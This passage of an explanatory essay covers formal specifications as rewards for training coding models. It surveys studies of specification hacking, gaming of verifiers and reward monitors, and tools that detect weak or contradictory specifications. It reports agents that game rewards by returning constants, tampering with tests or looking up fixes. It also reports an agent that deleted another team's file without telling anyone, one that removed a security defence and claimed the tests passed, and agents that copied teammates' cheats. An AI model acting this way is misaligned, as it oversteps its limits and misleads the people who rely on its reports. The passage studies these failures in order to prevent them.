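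The size limit shows why the last two columns are worth filling in. De Moura describes it as a by-product of the proof. The AI needed some bound and chose one that was large enough, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. *Why Lean?* calls the same limit a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand until they fill the memory. A client who believed de Moura might delete the limit to handle larger files, while one who believed *Why Lean?* would keep it. In a newer version of the theorem, shown in Lean's June talk, the caller sets the maximum output size, so any protection depends on that number. If someone had recorded the reason for the limit when Claude introduced it, the client would know which explanation is right.

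The approvals are the weakest part of this record. That is no criticism of Morrison, since lean-zip was an experiment without a client, but the same entries would be a serious problem in a paid project. An AI can fill in most of the table, but it must not enter the client's name in the last column unless the client has answered a question about that line.

Whether the record is good enough depends on how the software will be used. The open lines hardly matter for a company that compresses its own backups with the proved functions and has tried restoring a few with the C library. A website that unpacks ZIP files from strangers should rerun the 156-byte file on the version it receives, and refuse delivery if that version still crashes.

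## Training models with specifications as the reward

A client checks a delivered program a few times at most, while a company that trains a model on programming tasks may run the same kind of check hundreds of thousands of times and use the results to update the model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the reward often comes from a test suite or a program verifier, because both can check code without a person reading it.

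One common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a task's postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. Of eight attempts, seven contain a real algorithm but fail verification, and each earns 0.1 because it at least compiles. The eighth always returns 0, so it passes verification and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.2125, which gives the eighth attempt an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4.

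In ordinary use this weakness would rarely matter, because a model seldom answers a real request with a constant. Suppose it does so once in 1,000 attempts. If 60 training tasks have similar postconditions, and the model attempts each one eight times in each of 13 rounds, it makes 6,240 attempts. About six of them would be constants even if training didn't change the model, but each time a constant is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to produce another.

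### Specification hacking in Dafny

The eight attempts and 13 rounds come from an experiment in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis. Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write verified Dafny programs. The 618 training tasks came from the vericoding benchmark, and each contained a problem in plain language, a formal specification and an empty function. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received nothing if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or switched off the verifier.

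On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because of the partial credit, the final average means Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. This looks like rapid progress for a small model.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks, which the training software had logged throughout the run. The verified answers were often very short, and over time the model settled on repeated templates. Specification hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a weak specification without doing the intended task, explained much of this. Tan found three kinds of weakness:

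- **Trivial postconditions.** A task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed.
- **Leaked answers.** A task about the area left on a farm defined a function that calculates the area, then required the result to equal that function's output. The model just called the function.
- **Partial credit.** The 0.1 for compiling rewarded templates that compiled but proved nothing.

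A client would object to the first program but not necessarily to the second, which is correct if the leaked function it calls is correct. The leak matters in training because the model gets full reward without learning to write the algorithm.

The rules against cheating didn't help, because the model hadn't changed the specifications. The cowbell program even meets Tan's stricter definition of success, which requires an unchanged specification and a working verifier. Tan concludes that the specifications failed even though the verifier worked, and writes that the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". This seems right, and LC0033's empty list was the same kind of failure. But five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from hacking.

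Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for faithfulness, leaks and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. In a new run on these tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Removing unfaithful and leaky tasks cannot explain all of the difference from 0.581, since the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan changed the answer format. In a later run, the model could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times, and training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. Although 31.1% is lower than 58%, it is better evidence that the model learned something useful.

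### Whether any fixed reward can last

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every check is a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the two. A good reward would be practical at scale, faithful to the user's intent, and robust against a model that learns to exploit it. The team argues that most existing rewards have only two of the three. Tests are practical at scale and fairly robust but cover little of the intent. AI judges are practical at scale and more faithful, but models learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to use at scale.

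The team's strongest evidence comes from tasks based on real changes to GitHub projects, with the projects' tests as the reward. Some agents passed by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. The researchers wrote a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for such shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. They then compared models trained with and without it, and the averages over three benchmarks were:

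| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the last row would choose the worse model. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor to detect shortcuts in training and in the final comparison. A model that had learned to avoid the patterns the monitor detected, but not to avoid cheating, would also have scored well. The team tried to prevent this by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor.

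Judges of web pages had a similar problem. When the judge saw only the code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that used software to click through the page in a browser didn't reward the extra length.

From such results, *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. This is probably right for most requests, since the tests never capture the client's full intent, but it's too strong as a general rule. If a specification allows exactly one output for each input, and that output is the one the client wants, even a much more capable model can't gain by exploiting the specification and would have to attack the verifier instead. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether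 its behaviour meets a given non-trivial condition. A reward can avoid this limit by requiring the model to supply a proof, but some correct programs will then be rejected.

A small experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a fixed reward can resist gaming if it's strict enough. The task was to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, which made such lists fail. The researchers trained two identical models, one with each verifier. For the model trained with the weak verifier, a gap between its scores on the two verifiers appeared partway through training and kept growing. For the model trained with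 the strict one, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Helff and colleagues found the same shortcut in released models. GPT-5-mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high. Among the models tested, only those trained with verifier rewards took it, although they also differed from the others in ways besides training. The tests used logic puzzles rather than software, and the models are now old. But a client can easily apply the same remedy to software by changing names and values that shouldn't matter and running the program again.

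### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

A company can also train a model to write the specifications. A verifier alone is a poor reward because it accepts vacuous specifications. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a model for writing specifications that reject wrong outputs.

The model receives a finished Dafny program without its specification or proof hints and has to write both. Before training, another model suggests inputs for the program, the computer runs the program on them, and the helper model changes the results into plausible wrong ones. The reward then has four parts:

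1. 0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code that the system can extract.
2. 0.15 if the code compiles.
3. 0.30 if Dafny verifies it.
4. Up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

Scoring stops if the model fails any of the first three steps. The whole reward is zero if the model changes the program, tells the verifier to assume something, or writes an obviously vacuous clause such as "the result satisfies true".

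One of the paper's examples is a program that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Suppose the model writes one of three specifications for it. The weakest requires only that no element of a non-empty array be larger than the result. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the array, and the full one adds the requirement to return −1 for an empty array.

| Array | Wrong result | Weak | Stronger | Full |
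|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 | Allows | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | Allows | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | 99 | Allows | Allows | Rejects |
| **Total reward** | | **0.625** | **0.875** | **1.0** |

All three can pass verification, so a verifier-only reward would treat them as equal. The table also shows why vacuous clauses need a special rule. Without it, a vacuous specification would earn 0.50 for passing verification, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiled but failed. Even with the rule, "The result is at least −1" would presumably earn 0.50, because it isn't literally vacuous, although it allows all four wrong results.

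Huang and colleagues trained four small models and tested them on 232 longer programs from another dataset. With eight attempts per program, the largest model produced a verified answer for 16.8% of them, up from 11.2% before this training. The share of wrong outputs it rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. GPT-5.1 verified more programs (22.8%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong outputs (26.3%).

The researchers removed two parts of the reward in separate runs, using a smaller model and measuring single attempts. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer programs passed verification. Without the reward for verification, the share rejected rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed verification than before training. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected a lot, apparently including what the programs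 actually did. The paper reports no run without the zero-reward rules, so their effect is unknown.

SpecRL's main weakness for a client is that it assumes the program is correct. Take the faulty refund function that refuses refunds on day 30. A specification that requires a refund on day 30 fails verification and earns a reward of 0.20, while one that copies the mistake can earn 1.0. Models already tend to copy bugs from code into specifications, and this reward would reinforce that tendency wherever the training programs have bugs. SpecRL is a sensible way to document code that someone already trusts, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether new code is right.

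### Filtering generated specifications for training

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) starts from programming problems instead of finished Dafny programs. Its system took about 12,800 programming-contest problems, each with a Python solution and tests, and produced 2,751 verified Dafny programs for training other models.

A model first writes the function's signature, its preconditions and postconditions, and a set of tests. Dafny then checks the specification's soundness and completeness on the tests, much as in Lahiri's method. The model gets the results and tries again. Each round of error correction tended to weaken the postconditions, presumably because deleting a condition is an easy way to get rid of an error message, so the soundness and completeness checks turned out to be necessary.

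Once the specification passes, the system freezes it. A model then writes the code and proof. It may add postconditions, but it can't remove any or change the preconditions. Dafny must verify the result, and the compiled program must pass the tests. In one example from a run without the soundness and completeness checks, a function that detects arithmetic progressions had no postcondition.

The researchers also kept failed attempts and their repairs, which gave them 19,385 training examples in total. After training on these, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 65.8% of the tasks in the DafnySynthesis benchmark within five attempts, up from 15.8%. When they left out the soundness and completeness checks, it solved 58.4%.

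The difference of 7.4 percentage points probably understates how much the filters help. DafnySynthesis counts an answer as solved if Dafny verifies it and the specification isn't trivial. It doesn't check whether the specification matches the request, so a model that had learned to write slightly weak specifications could still score well.

### Supplied or generated rewards

Good specifications from people are scarce, and they don't improve as the model does. Tan's first run had only 618 training tasks, and by the end the model scored 0.752 on those tasks but 0.539 on unseen ones, a sign of overfitting. Even when people wrote the tasks, they didn't write the formal specifications, which were translated, probably by a model.

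A fixed reference can also stop the model from improving. Huang and colleagues compared their SpecRL reward with one that gives full credit to any specification at least as strong as the dataset's own. For a function that searches a list for an item with a given name, the dataset's specification rejected only two of eight wrong outputs, because it didn't constrain the result "not found". The model trained against the dataset's specifications wrote one that rejected five and got full credit, while the SpecRL model's specification rejected all eight.

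Generated specifications and tests are cheap by comparison. Huang and colleagues spent roughly $250 to generate 58,256 wrong outputs for about 5,000 programs. But a mistake in generated training data spreads further than a mistake in one client's specification. A shop owner who finds a wrong refund rule can correct one file, but if a company trains a model on thousands of specifications that omit the same kind of condition, the model may omit it for every later client. ATLAS trains its model to imitate examples, so the model would probably produce weak specifications about as often as they appear in the data. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it also steers the model toward the specifications that are easiest to exploit.

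The tests that came with the contest problems gave ATLAS some evidence from outside the model that wrote the specifications. *The Verification Horizon* describes another outside source, the replies of software engineers using a coding assistant at work. An AI labelled more than 535,000 exchanges. Of the replies after the opening requests, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

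These replies are plentiful and come from the people whose intent matters. However, users who move on to the next request may be satisfied, or may not have noticed a mistake. The users in this study were senior engineers, who could read the code. A shop owner who can't read code would probably miss many more mistakes.

### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

In some training tasks, and some real ones, the tests don't match the request. An agent that has learned to make tests pass may then ignore the request. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a case in which an agent's instructions were to preserve a security defence, but a corrupted test required the opposite. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

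Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to find such contradictions before the agent starts. One model writes a Lean specification from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. In a separate step, a model translates the tests into Lean, and a third step connects the two. If they conflict, Lean checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. The researchers tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, after corrupting the tests. They compared it with a panel of five judgements by the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

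| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Missed the conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Raised a false alarm on an uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but SpecGuard's miss rate, which the paper emphasizes, is almost five times lower because it marks uncertain cases as inconclusive. That helps only if somebody reviews those cases. Holding them back along with the detected conflicts would stop about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but also about 24% of the good ones. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts.

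The tool's other advantage is the proof, which it produced for 51.1% of the corrupted tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean can check the proof without relying on the model, but it cannot check the translations the proof depends on. The researchers read 60 of the proved cases from four models and found that six were spurious and two were weak. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, the tool found nine and proved eight of those, missed one, and was inconclusive on twelve.

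SpecGuard wouldn't have flagged the cowbell task. The task's postcondition only rules out negative results, so a correct program satisfies both it and the description, and there is no contradiction to prove. Detecting weak specifications requires testing them against wrong outputs, as SpecRL and ATLAS do. A company that filters training tasks should run both checks, and so should a client who inherits a test suite.

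### How often deployed agents cheat

Clients can't inspect the rewards that shaped the model they use, but they can look at how it behaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

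*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

Cheating rates vary enough between models to matter when a client chooses one. The low rates also suggest that training on rewards doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, though Gray Swan's figures don't show what the companies with lower rates did differently. The figures measure misconduct, not the quality of specifications. A client can still get the wrong program from an agent that doesn't cheat, if the agent misreads the request and then passes a weak test.

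The client's instructions may also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Clients should therefore probably avoid presenting the tests as the whole job, and keep a few examples hidden from the agent.

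If a check catches one agent in a team cheating, the client should also remove that agent's solution from the shared files before its teammates read it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".
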